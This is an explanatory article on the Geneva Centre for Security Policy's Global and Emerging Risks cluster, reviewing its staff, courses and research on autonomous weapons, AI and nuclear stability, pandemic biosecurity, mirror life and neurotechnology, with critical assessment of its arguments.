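# The Global and Emerging Risks programme of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy

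## What the programme is and who runs it

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a foundation under Swiss law that trains officials, hosts discreet talks between states in dispute, and publishes research on international security. The GCSP calls a team that works on one theme a "cluster". Its Global and Emerging Risks cluster studies what artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons, biotechnology and neurotechnology mean for war and international politics.

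The Centre grew out of a nine-month course on disarmament and security, which the Swiss government set up for Swiss and foreign officials after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met near Geneva in 1985, according to the GCSP's annual report for 2023. Ten years later the Swiss minister Adolf Ogi initiated a permanent foundation to widen the course's reach, and eleven states agreed to send representatives to its council. In 1996 Switzerland joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme of cooperation with countries outside the alliance, and made the GCSP its practical contribution.

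By the end of 2025 the council had 55 member states plus the Canton of Geneva, according to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States, China, India, Pakistan and Ukraine all have seats. The Centre spent 16.1 million Swiss francs that year. Most of its money comes from the Swiss government and about a quarter from third parties, including the European Union, private foundations and member states that pay voluntarily, as China and the United States have both done in recent years. Teaching remains the core activity, and in 2025 the GCSP ran 85 seminars and workshops for 1,960 people from more than 130 countries. Its dialogue staff gathered experts to work out how a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine could function, and continued informal talks on the Arctic. The Centre publishes its research in five series, from quick In Focus notes to the more academic Geneva Papers.

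### The cluster and its staff

The cluster has had other names and is now also abbreviated as GERC. GCSP's page *Global and Emerging Risks* lists three "pillars" of the cluster's work: traditional geopolitical risk and international conflict, geopolitical risk for private companies, and the effect of disruptive technology on security and geopolitics. The technologies it monitors are AI, synthetic biology, neuroscience, quantum computing and nanotechnology.

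Jean-Marc Rickli heads the team. He holds a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and taught at King's College London and at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi before he came to Geneva. According to his GCSP staff profile, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, he also co-chairs a working group on emerging security challenges in the Partnership for Peace Consortium, a network of defence academies and institutes, and represents the GCSP at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The profile carries a disclaimer that experts' views are their own and not necessarily the Centre's, so Rickli's papers present his own arguments rather than GCSP positions. The GCSP has an obvious reason for the disclaimer, since it is a foundation whose council includes both the United States and China.

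Tobias Knappe, a senior project and research officer, coordinates the Polymath Initiative, the cluster's two-year fellowship for scientists. According to GCSP's *Mr Tobias Knappe*, he previously worked on the GCSP's foresight projects and, before that, for the German and European parliaments. Federico Mantellassi, a former member of staff, wrote several papers with Rickli.

The GCSP gives no headcount for the cluster in its annual report and does not list its budget separately. Rickli is the only expert named on the cluster's page, so the permanent team is probably small. The cluster spends a good deal of its time on speaking. The GCSP counts more than 50 presentations by the cluster in 2025, at venues from Davos to Seoul, and more than 50 media interviews. The cluster also advises the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces on digitalisation.

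### The argument for resilience

The cluster explains its outlook most fully in GCSP's *Global and emerging risk training in Geneva*, which defines a threat as requiring an actor with both the capability and the intention to do harm. If either is missing, the danger is a risk. By this definition, a neighbouring state with a large army but no hostile plans is a risk, and so is a sect that wants to release a pathogen but does not know how to make one. The cluster holds that states faced threats during the Cold War and face risks today. It describes risks as "the product of the probability and utility of some future events", and infers that they are more subjective than threats and therefore more numerous.

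The two definitions don't quite fit together. A one per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives and a fifty per cent chance of losing 20 both come to ten expected deaths, whether or not anybody intended them, so the second definition covers threats as well. The claim that threats have given way to risks is only an assertion, and a shaky one. Accidental nuclear war, which involves no hostile intention, was a central worry during the Cold War, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine plainly involved both intention and capability. On its current page, the GCSP cites the war in Ukraine as one reason why "the scope of potential threats broadens dramatically", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

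The cluster next argues that power is spreading. Advances in the digital, neurological, biological and atomic fields are becoming easier to obtain, so armed groups and even individuals with few resources can have effects that once required a state. The cluster supports this claim with a mechanism, since easier access lets more actors try, but here it gives no example of an individual who has had strategic impact and doesn't discuss what actors need besides access. A group that can download a design may still lack the materials, laboratory skill or organisation to use it. The claim is also in tension with the opening definition, because if the sect in the pathogen example acquires the means to make the pathogen, the risk becomes a threat.

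Technologies also converge, meaning that people combine them to get effects that none has alone. For example, an AI model can propose a genetic sequence that a laboratory then builds. The cluster says that convergence makes technology more disruptive and its impact harder to predict, but it doesn't explain why. The number of possible combinations could support the claim, since seven technologies make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, far more than any ministry has specialists to follow. That number doesn't measure danger, however, because most pairings may have little effect and some help the defender, as when AI screens orders for dangerous DNA.

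The cluster also claims that policy goes out of date faster and faster because technology advances exponentially while human thinking is linear. If a capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 2 after one year. A planner who expects the same gain of 1 each year will predict 6 after five years and 11 after ten, but the true figures are 32 and 1,024. The argument is strong if technology does grow exponentially, but the cluster offers no measurements to show that it does, for AI or for anything else on its list. It would be surprising if nanotechnology and neurotechnology kept the same pace as computing. There is more evidence for the claim about linear thinking than the cluster presents, since psychologists have found in experiments that people underestimate compound growth, but institutions can calculate that growth instead of relying on intuition.

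The cluster therefore concludes that security policy should shift from defence to resilience, meaning a whole society's ability to withstand harm that nobody can entirely prevent. Governments would no longer carry the task alone. This is the best-argued step in the cluster's reasoning. If dangers are too many to counter one by one and resources are finite, it makes sense to spend on limiting the damage from whichever arrives. The conclusion depends only on the large number of dangers, so it would hold even if technology advanced at a steady rate.

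The cluster gives the example of deepfakes, which are synthetic videos or recordings that pass for real. An attacker can circulate them to sow confusion and erode trust in democratic institutions while staying below the threshold of war, so the target state has no grounds for a military response. Deepfakes also grow more realistic as the tools improve. The cluster therefore considers traditional defence ineffective and says a resilient society can reduce the impact. It doesn't explain how, but newsrooms could verify footage before running it, election officials could set up a fast, trusted channel for corrections, and voters could look for a second source.

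It is a persuasive case for resilience, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Whoever runs such a campaign has the intention to harm and, with the tools in hand, the capability, which makes the campaign a threat by the cluster's definition. An army is useless against it because of the form of the attack. The claim that defence fails is also too hasty, because states can respond without using military force. They can expose the operators, sanction them, or press platforms to remove the material. The cluster does not compare any of these options with resilience, or consider that resilience might backfire. Citizens who learn to doubt every video may also doubt the genuine ones, which would give an attacker who set out to erode trust part of what it wanted.

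The bigger gap is that "defence or resilience" leaves out prevention, which makes the choice too narrow for the biological risks on the cluster's own list. Surviving an engineered pandemic could involve so much more harm than surviving a wave of fake videos that controlling who obtains the ingredients looks like the better first priority, with resilience as the fallback.

### Two courses

The cluster teaches this outlook in short courses for working professionals. One of them, *The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies 2025*, covers the convergence of AI, synthetic biology, neurotechnology, robotics, autonomous mobility, renewable energy and blockchain. Participants work through case studies and planning exercises on the combined effects of these technologies, mainly on security, broadly defined to include economic and psychological harm. The course is for executives and policymakers,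 and the standard fee was 1,275 Swiss francs. The GCSP scheduled the next edition online for 12 May 2026. The syllabus only partly matches the cluster's research. The listed topics omit quantum computing and nanotechnology, which are both on the cluster's watch-list, and add renewable energy and blockchain, perhaps for a business audience.

The other course, *Looking at the Edge*, concerns "frontier risks", the cluster's term for foreseeable dangers that have not yet materialised. The 2026 edition, scheduled online for 3 November, covers outer space, environmental resource management, AI and cyber security. Participants also practise foresight, learn to trace how changes in one part of the international system affect others, and prepare to communicate in a crisis. The GCSP aims the course at people who work in risk, strategy and foresight at companies, governments and international or non-governmental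 organisations, so it serves the cluster's company pillar as much as its technology one.

Its rationale is COVID-19, which caught most organisations unprepared and, in the cluster's view, showed the need to invest in anticipation. But public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, so the failure was largely one of preparation rather than anticipation. There is also some tension between teaching people to anticipate and telling them that converging technologies are increasingly unpredictable. The two are compatible if the purpose of foresight is to widen the range of futures an organisation prepares for, not to predict which one will happen.

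### Other technology work at the GCSP

Several other GCSP teams work on technology, and their work can be mistaken for the cluster's. The Global Cyber and Security Policy team handles cyber security. Gazmend Huskaj heads it, according to the draft programme for GCSP's online course *Cyber Security in the context of International Security* (2026). In 2025 his team compared eight European cyber strategies, worked with the consultancy Deloitte on the risks quantum computing poses to cyber security, and produced weekly briefings for senior decision-makers. It also runs a student competition, described in GCSP's *Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge Geneva*, in which university teams tackle the policy problems of a cyber crisis. The GCSP held the 2025 round with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and 27 teams from 16 countries took part.

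The closest overlap is with Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist who leads the Centre's work on geopolitics and global futures. He heads its Transformative Technologies cluster, which covers subjects including AI, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces. He also designed and chairs the annual Transformative Technologies course, which Rickli's team does not run. The next edition, GCSP's *Transformative Technologies and Security 2027*, has no confirmed dates. It gives much more attention to ethics than Rickli's courses do, with sessions on human enhancement, surveillance and responsibility. Al-Rodhan also created an online symposium, GCSP's *Geopolitics and Global Futures Symposium 2026*, with topics ranging from space warfare to the neurobiology of conflict.

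Tobias Vestner, who directs the Research and Policy Advice Department and heads the Security and Law team, handles legal questions, according to GCSP's *Dr Tobias Vestner*. In 2025 he published on how AI is changing the law of targeting and on what states can learn from legal reviews of cyber weapons when reviewing AI-enabled ones. These reviews check that a new weapon complies with international law. The Arms Control and Disarmament team researches military AI and strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or build up arms. Rickli's cluster also works on both subjects.

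The GCSP lists eight works from 2025 under the heading "New Technologies and Emerging Risks". Al-Rodhan wrote five of them. Huskaj wrote one on offensive cyber operations, Renaud Jolivet wrote a paper on neurotechnology and drone warfare, and Rickli and Knappe wrote a short note on cognitive warfare.

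## Autonomous weapons and nuclear stability: the agenda up to 2021

The cluster grew out of a larger unit, the Emerging Security Challenges Programme, which Gustav Lindstrom headed around 2015. According to GCSP's *Emerging Security Challenges Programme Fact Sheet*, the programme covered three groups of issues: the security implications of new technology, the management of resources such as food and water, and long-standing transnational problems such as arms proliferation, cyber vulnerabilities and terrorism. In 2015 the staff worked on the Arms Trade Treaty, offered training on climate change and helped run the student cyber competition that the GCSP's cyber team now organises.

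By July 2018, when Rickli published *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*, he led a Global Risk and Resilience cluster inside the programme. It is unclear when the GCSP set up the cluster. He was still head of global risk and resilience on 27 January 2020, when the Swedish think tank Frivärld published his brief *Containing Emerging Technologies Impact on International Security*. By 17 June 2021, the GCSP was introducing him as Head of Global and Emerging Risks in its video *Biden-Putin Geneva Summit*, so the name had changed between those dates.

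The end of the older programme is just as hard to date, but by 2021 other teams had taken over much of its work. A Human Security cluster taught courses on the environment and climate, and a Cyber Security cluster ran the student competition. Rickli's team kept emerging technology and geopolitics. *Anticipating emerging challenges*, a chapter of GCSP's annual report for 2021, also assigns the team early warning and the study of how war and violence are changing. The team contributed to 37 presentations and panels that year and gave 21 interviews, fewer of each than in 2025.

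### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Much of Rickli's early work concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch, states have debated them since 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, began pushing governments to do so. The debate moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. After three informal meetings, the parties began formal talks in 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts, where Rickli represents the GCSP. Only states make decisions there, by consensus, so one government can block a treaty.

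The main dispute is whether the existing laws of war are enough. Russia says they already govern autonomous weapons, while most participating governments reply that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the expert group is to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States have put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

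In a 2018 article in the magazine *UN Special*, Rickli discussed AI, human activities and future autonomous weapons. He cited it in his chapter of *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), for the claim that an AI arms race will involve many more actors than the nuclear one did, and not only states. He reasoned that new technologies are expensive to develop but become cheap once companies sell them, and that an algorithm costs almost nothing to copy.

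His precedent is the armed drone, which first appeared during the Vietnam War but was unavailable to non-state groups until the end of the 2000s. In the 2017 Battle of Mosul, Islamic State fixed 40-millimetre grenades to drones and killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in a single week. This is good evidence that cheap hardware spreads but weaker evidence about autonomy, since a person can steer a drone that drops grenades.

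Rickli also expected armed groups and other unconventional organisations to adopt weapons based on machine learning before regular armies did. Nobody can fully retrace how such a system reaches a decision, so the weapon is less predictable than armies want. To show how autonomous systems can fail, he pointed to a 2016 hacking contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran between machines. One system stopped halfway through, and another made a repair that crippled the machine it was supposed to protect.

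Justin Bronk, writing in the same SIPRI volume, gives a reason to doubt that armies will hold back. He argues that an enemy in a major war will jam the links between pilotless combat aircraft and their controllers, so the aircraft are worth buying only if they can fight without those links. He concludes that they must be autonomous "almost by logical necessity", although a human could still approve each attack whenever the link works. Later events have favoured his view. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

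Rickli's pessimism about the diplomacy has held up better. He named Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States among the countries that had blocked progress towards a ban since 2014, and concluded that an arms race in AI was coming. Four of the five still resisted binding rules in 2026, according to press accounts that Stanciuc collected. A blocked treaty leaves states free to build the weapons but doesn't show that they will. Rickli's better evidence for an arms race is a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board urged the department to speed up its use of autonomy to stay ahead of adversaries who would do the same.

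### AI and the ability to retaliate

The UN talks cover conventional weapons only, which leaves them with a blind spot on nuclear ones, as Boulanin (2018) points out in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*. Rickli's SIPRI chapter, "The destabilizing prospects of artificial intelligence for nuclear strategy, deterrence and stability", is about that gap. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

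1. Deterrence is stable when a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back, because an attacker then has nothing to gain by going first.
2. Missile submarines secure that ability. Before they existed, an attacker could in theory have destroyed every bomber and silo at once. Nobody can do that to submarines, since only the commander of each boat knows where it is.
3. AI can combine data from many kinds of sensors to find hidden launchers, and underwater drones could chase submarines.
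4. A state can lose confidence in its submarines merely by believing that an adversary has this ability.
5. AI can therefore make a first strike more attractive, even before the technology works.

In a crisis, a state that believes its rival can track all its submarines has a reason to fire early, because it may lose the means to retaliate if it waits. The rival can guess this and so has its own reason to fire first. Bronk describes the same pressure as "use or lose" when he considers what pilotless aircraft could do to states that rely on air defences.

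The first two premises are standard deterrence theory. The third is much weaker, and Rickli concedes that the technology for chasing submarines is not mature. Boulanin, who edited the SIPRI volume, considered a credible AI threat to retaliatory forces still very theoretical. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of locating each of five boats, it would find all five only 59 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one boat would survive to retaliate, and one boat can destroy many cities. A country with a single submarine on patrol would be much more vulnerable, so the argument is strongest for small nuclear powers.

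Rickli warns in the chapter that AI systems are opaque, that they reproduce the biases in their data and that an adversary can fool them with forged inputs. These weaknesses should make a leader less willing to stake the country's survival on an AI system having found every enemy submarine. They also allow the defender to feed the attacker's sensors false signals. The unreliability of AI, which Rickli treats as another source of instability, may well be stabilising when AI is used to find submarines.

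Rickli considers the fourth premise the most serious problem at present. He takes it from Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who argued that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. Their argument is sound, because a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one.

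His main example doesn't quite fit, though. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin boasted of unmanned submersibles that could travel between continents, carry nuclear warheads and evade any defence. Such a weapon would be used to retaliate, not to find other countries' submarines. If anything, a state that believed the boast should be less inclined to attack Russia. The example shows that leaders exaggerate, but not that any state has begun to doubt its own deterrent.

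Rickli recommends that nuclear powers give the highest priority to communicating clearly and accurately about their AI capabilities. This would help if their rivals believed them. But a state that could track a rival's submarines would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial would carry little information. States would have to back their statements with some form of inspection or shared technical evidence, which navies are unlikely to offer for anti-submarine work.

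### Less time to decide

The chapter's separate argument about decision-making is the more convincing of the two. Rickli uses an estimate that leaders have around 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. Faster missiles shorten that time, and so could AI "advisers" that assess a threat and recommend a response. An official who cannot check the AI's reasoning has to decide in that time whether to trust it. Rickli thinks a fully automated launch is unlikely because states want humans to keep that decision. He is more worried that wrong information from an algorithm will lead humans to escalate by accident.

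This doesn't require anyone to find a submarine or connect AI to a nuclear weapon. RAND's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) took a similar view, describing AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and the hazard as AI encouraging humans to take catastrophic risks. Six years after Rickli's chapter, SIPRI (2025) warned that military AI outside nuclear systems may still shorten decision times, and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. It also still listed the threat to retaliatory forces.

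It is unclear how much AI would reduce the time leaders have to decide. A tool that processes sensor data faster could leave them more of their 30 minutes for thinking, and a good one might expose a false alarm. The outcome depends on whether governments use the minutes they save to deliberate or to act sooner, and Rickli doesn't discuss the possibility that they would deliberate.

The GCSP held a roundtable on AI and nuclear command, control and communications in December 2023 and made the subject its focus for 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva Centre for Security Policy*. This work is part of a dialogue on nuclear risk among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which the GCSP convenes with the Strategic Foresight Group.

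### Machines as surrogates

Rickli's broadest work of the period is *Surrogate warfare* (Krieg and Rickli, 2019), a book written with Andreas Krieg, a defence scholar at King's College London. It uses the term for any arrangement in which a state or armed group hands the burden of fighting to a substitute. Rebel militias and mercenaries are familiar examples, but the book also devotes a chapter to the more unusual claim that machines can be substitutes.

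The argument starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who analysed war through the state, the soldier and the people. Surrogates shift much of the burden of war to groups outside these three. A government can fight without sending its own troops to die, and so without asking much of its public, but it gives up some control because a militia has its own aims. Krieg and Rickli treat Iran as the most accomplished user of human surrogates, through the armed groups that its Quds Force trains and equips abroad.

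Krieg and Rickli begin their discussion of machines with the armed drone. Its crew can strike from another continent, so the state using it risks losing an aircraft but not a pilot. They expect such systems to become more autonomous and to merge with cyber operations, until the systems act too fast for meaningful human control. They also expect governments to find this hard to regulate, because much of the innovation comes from private companies.

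The comparison has some merit politically, because a government may be readier to start a war if fewer of its own people would die. But the concept should be most useful for understanding control, and there the two kinds of surrogate differ. A militia disobeys its patron because it has different aims. A remotely controlled drone has no aims of its own, which makes it more like a long-range missile than a militia. Autonomous machines can escape control, but they do so through error or unforeseen behaviour, which has to be addressed by testing and engineering. Paying a militia more may buy its loyalty, but payment can't correct a machine's errors. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy who endorsed Krieg and Rickli's book, asked whether states can hand over the risks of war and still keep other agendas from taking priority, a question that applies better to militias than to machines.

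In a review also titled *Surrogate Warfare*, the international relations scholar John Williams (2020) accepted the book's core claims but called its ethics chapter probably the weakest. He found its history of just war theory too crude and its treatment of when war is justified something of a checklist. He also objected that Krieg and Rickli announce a revolution in warfare but apply the old ethical concepts to it without asking whether those concepts should change too. The complaint is fair, although a checklist may be enough to show that wars that place little burden on the state waging them strain the principle of last resort.

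Another of Williams's criticisms matters more for policy. Krieg and Rickli don't consider bringing software engineers within the law of armed conflict, or relying on the culture of technology companies as a soft form of regulation. They could have cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone footage, which happened largely because Google's staff objected. If private companies do most of the innovating, as the book maintains, such pressure is one of the few ways to influence them.

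### Early proposals on malicious use

In his 2020 brief for Frivärld, Rickli moved from armies to misuse in general. He described AI and deep learning as vital to the convergence of scientific fields, and discussed how to mitigate malicious use of the results. The SIPRI chapter explains how AI aids such misuse. AI makes attacks less demanding in terms of money, manpower and "psychological distance", so more people can attempt them and each person can attempt more. It can also make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

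In SIPRI's volume, Rickli called for a new kind of arms control that would cover conventional and nuclear weapons together and address the spread of technology to smaller powers and non-state groups. Covering both kinds of weapon would address a real problem, since a conventional drone that hunts nuclear submarines falls between existing treaties. The spread of technology is harder to control because of the copying problem Rickli himself raised. Inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missiles, and an armed group will not sign a treaty. Controls have a better chance with physical parts, such as explosives, sensors and specialised vehicles, but they would have done little about the drones at Mosul, because Islamic State could buy that technology off the shelf.

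## Biotechnology, neurotechnology and cognitive warfare, 2021 to 2025

Before 2021, Rickli wrote most of the cluster's published work, and most of it was about AI. Over the next four years, the work also covered biology and the brain, and scientists on the cluster's fellowship wrote a good part of it.

### The Polymath Initiative

The GCSP created the fellowship to counter what it calls "silo thinking", in which researchers develop technologies without considering policy and officials write policies that lag behind the research. GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* proposes training "translators", scientists who can work with both groups. In the first of their two years, fellows learn about governance, ethics and security through the Centre's workshops, events and courses. In the second, they can write for its publications. Applicants need strong technical expertise in AI, cybersecurity, neurotechnology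 or synthetic biology. The fellows have all held posts elsewhere, mostly at universities.

The GCSP's main page on the initiative gives its launch date as May 2021, but the GCSP's *Webinar “The Good, the Bad and The Ugly”* (2021) gives 7 December 2021. An online public presentation took place on the December date, so the GCSP may have started the initiative in May and announced it later.

The GCSP advertises four fields, but the first two cohorts had three fellows each and nobody for cybersecurity. In 2025, according to GCSP's annual report, two new fellows in AI and cybersecurity joined the two existing ones in neurotechnology and synthetic biology. GCSP's *Former Fellows* lists five Polymath fellows for that year, two of them new. Nicole Nichols, a machine-learning security engineer at Palo Alto Networks, holds the AI place, and Fred Heiding, a researcher at the University of California,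 Berkeley, holds the cybersecurity place, according to GCSP's *Dr Nicole Nichols* and *Dr Fred Heiding*. Kate Adamala and Renaud Jolivet therefore seem to have stayed on for a second term.

| Cohort | AI | Synthetic biology | Neurotechnology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Sandra Scott-Hayward | Kevin Esvelt | Ricardo Chavarriaga | none |
| 2023–2025 | Barry O'Sullivan | Kate Adamala | Renaud Jolivet | none |
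| 2025–2027 (apparent) | Nicole Nichols | Kate Adamala | Renaud Jolivet | Fred Heiding |

The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has supported the initiative since its launch. It funds two of the four places for 2025–2027. The other two come from the EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that makes grants for work on dangers to humanity's long-term future. The GCSP doesn't say which funder pays for which fellow.

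The GCSP blames both scientists and policymakers for the silos, but the fellowship takes only scientists, so it addresses only half of the problem. A biologist's two years with the GCSP won't improve a ministry's understanding of synthetic biology unless someone in the ministry asks the biologist for advice. The Centre's courses for officials may fill some of the gap.

The initiative's publication list also slightly overstates its output, because it includes articles by Rickli from as early as 2018, three years before the launch. Fellows wrote or co-wrote six of the listed GCSP papers, including two by Esvelt and two by Scott-Hayward, who wrote on securing AI systems.

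### Why Esvelt expects many people to be able to start a pandemic

The most ambitious of the six is by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, argued that within a decade tens of thousands of people could have what they need to start a pandemic single-handedly. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Many trained scientists can already make a virus in the laboratory once its genetic sequence is public.
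2. What protects the world is ignorance, because in 2022 nobody knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic.
3. Some publicly funded researchers are trying to identify such viruses and publish their sequences, in order to prevent natural outbreaks.
4. If they succeed, everyone with the skill gains the ability, including any who want to kill as many people as possible.
5. Threats of punishment don't deter such people, and vaccines would arrive too late.

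For the last step, he uses the omicron variant of COVID-19. Governments hope to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but 100 days after scientists sequenced omicron, it had infected about a quarter of people in the United States. An attacker who released a virus in several airports at once would give it a head start.

Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 people have the skill. The United States awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over twenty years. He assumes that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields can do the same work, which brings the total to 10,000, and that the country trains a third of the world's total. Because the estimate is based on degrees, it is weak evidence of how many holders could do the work alone and in secret. Esvelt's summary gives a more cautious figure of more than 1,000.

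Esvelt can only guess how many would want to release a virus. He cites Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who worked on biological weapons for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and considers a 1 per cent annual chance that someone releases any given identified virus "quite conservative". Endo is an awkward example because he had the training, money and intention, yet the cult's biological programme failed and it killed people with nerve gas instead. Esvelt responds that someone like Endo would find the work much easier today.

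The argument still holds if the guess is much lower. At 1 per cent a year, one identified virus leads to about one expected release per century. Esvelt believes that there are over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses in nature as there are severe natural pandemics in a century, so any particular virus has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic naturally in that time. Identifying it would then lead to about a hundred deaths for each life saved, even if identification always prevented the natural outbreak. Deaths caused would equal lives saved only if the annual chance of release fell to about one in 10,000. A defender of the research has to argue that the risk is that low, that far fewer such viruses exist, or that studying one virus helps against many others.

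### What the evidence on access shows

Esvelt's first premise depends on how much laboratory skill people can learn from written instructions. He thinks detailed protocols have largely replaced "tacit knowledge", the know-how people pick up by working beside someone experienced. He adds that a typical advance takes about five years to reach undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach secondary-school students.

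AI could shorten those times by acting as a tutor. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that generation could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, and it suggests that the novices lacked more than information.

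But the trial doesn't address most of Esvelt's argument. The people he counts have doctorates, and the trial didn't test what they can do with or without AI. It also didn't test whether AI could help someone work out which virus to make, the knowledge Esvelt regards as the real barrier. A trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The result is still a reason to doubt that the number of capable people has already grown far beyond trained scientists.

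### Delay, detect and defend

Esvelt's first response is to delay the spread of the dangerous knowledge and materials. He proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the small group of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. The treaty would only need to stop reputable laboratories from publishing, since he thinks nobody would believe a rogue state's results without independent proof. He would also hold institutions liable for catastrophes that their research makes possible and require them to insure against it, so that professional risk analysts put a price on the danger.

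The other part of delay is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In 2022 screening was voluntary, and members of the industry group that screens supplied about 80 per cent of the market. Esvelt wants governments to make it universal, which he expects would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He has an interest in the proposal because he co-founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such a system, although the plan is to offer the service free. Because DNA is a physical product, governments can control it more easily than software.

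Detection means reading all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater and looking for any sequence whose share grows exponentially. Every pandemic has to spread this way, so the method can detect a pathogen that no one knew to look for. Esvelt estimates that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than a billion dollars a year, and a basic global network tens of millions.

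Defence in Esvelt's plan means preventing infection instead of treating it. He would stockpile protective equipment that workers would trust during a very lethal outbreak, and give it first to those who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, about a tenth of the US population. He would also harden supply chains and install germicidal lights to clean the air in buildings. In 2022 the equipment did not yet exist at the required quality and cost, and Esvelt said only that the lights "appear to be harmless to humans".

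*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Esvelt co-wrote, kept the equipment and the safer buildings and gave medical research a role in finding cures for people already infected. Outside the GCSP, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, has adopted the three-part plan as its strategy, according to Founders Pledge's *SecureBio*.

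The plan is better balanced than the cluster's general case for resilience, which leaves out prevention. Defence is what the cluster means by resilience, and delay provides the time to build it. Delay would also require the most from other people, since biologists would have to give up some openness, and Esvelt concedes that their culture rewards publication. The detection network and the equipment would also help against natural pandemics, so governments could justify paying for them even if they thought his fear of lone attackers exaggerated.

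### The warning on mirror life

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who succeeded Esvelt in the synthetic biology place, helped warn about a more distant danger, mirror life. This would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one. Adamala is the first-named author of *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* on 12 December 2024, and of a technical report on mirror bacteria dated the same day. GCSP lists both among the initiative's publications. She and her colleagues feared that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

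This conflicts somewhat with Esvelt's advice that scientists who discover a catastrophic hazard should not "warn the world" before a countermeasure exists. Timing explains most of the difference. A warning about a virus that thousands of people can already make would hand them a weapon, whereas a warning about an organism that nobody can yet make gives funders a chance to stop supporting the work before the hazard exists. Esvelt also wanted reviewers to catch dangerous projects before the laboratory work began.

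The warning is probably the most prominent publication associated with a Polymath fellow. The fellowship's contribution is harder to judge, because Adamala was one of many authors and the work was published outside the GCSP.

### Neurotechnology

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter brain activity. Devices that help patients may also interest armies. Rickli was writing about the use of neurotechnology in war by December 2020. In 2021 he and Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, contributed "The Security and Military Implications of Neurotechnology and Artificial Intelligence" to a book on clinical neurotechnology.

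The programme's work on neurotechnology then turned from military uses to regulation. In April 2023 Ricardo Chavarriaga, the first neurotechnology fellow, published *Neurotechnologies: The New Frontier for International Governance* with Rickli and Federico Mantellassi. Four months later Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser (2023) drew on it in *Peace of Mind* to argue that regulators of AI and regulators of neurotechnology should learn from each other because the two fields are converging. They also discussed "neurorights", proposed human rights that would protect a person's brain and mental life. Chile has already regulated brain data. Jolivet, a professor of neural engineering at Maastricht University, returned to military uses in August 2025 with *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*. As the title indicates, the link with drones is largely a forecast.

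Existing devices can record brain activity from outside the skull in several ways. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and companies already sell EEG headsets to consumers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging gives a more detailed picture, but the person has to lie still inside a large scanner. Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine, and the most capable require surgery.

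Rickli and colleagues go well beyond this when they list "false sense perceptions caused by BCIs" among the tools for manipulating an adversary. An attacker can't put implants into an enemy population, and nobody can scan a crowd without its knowledge. For such an attack to matter strategically, millions of people would have to adopt devices that can write to the brain as well as read from it, and the attacker would then have to hack those devices. That is conceivable, but it is a long way from a consumer headset that picks up blurred signals through the scalp. The more immediate danger is to privacy, because companies can collect brain data from willing customers and someone else can buy or steal it. Rules like Chile's suit that problem better than arms control does.

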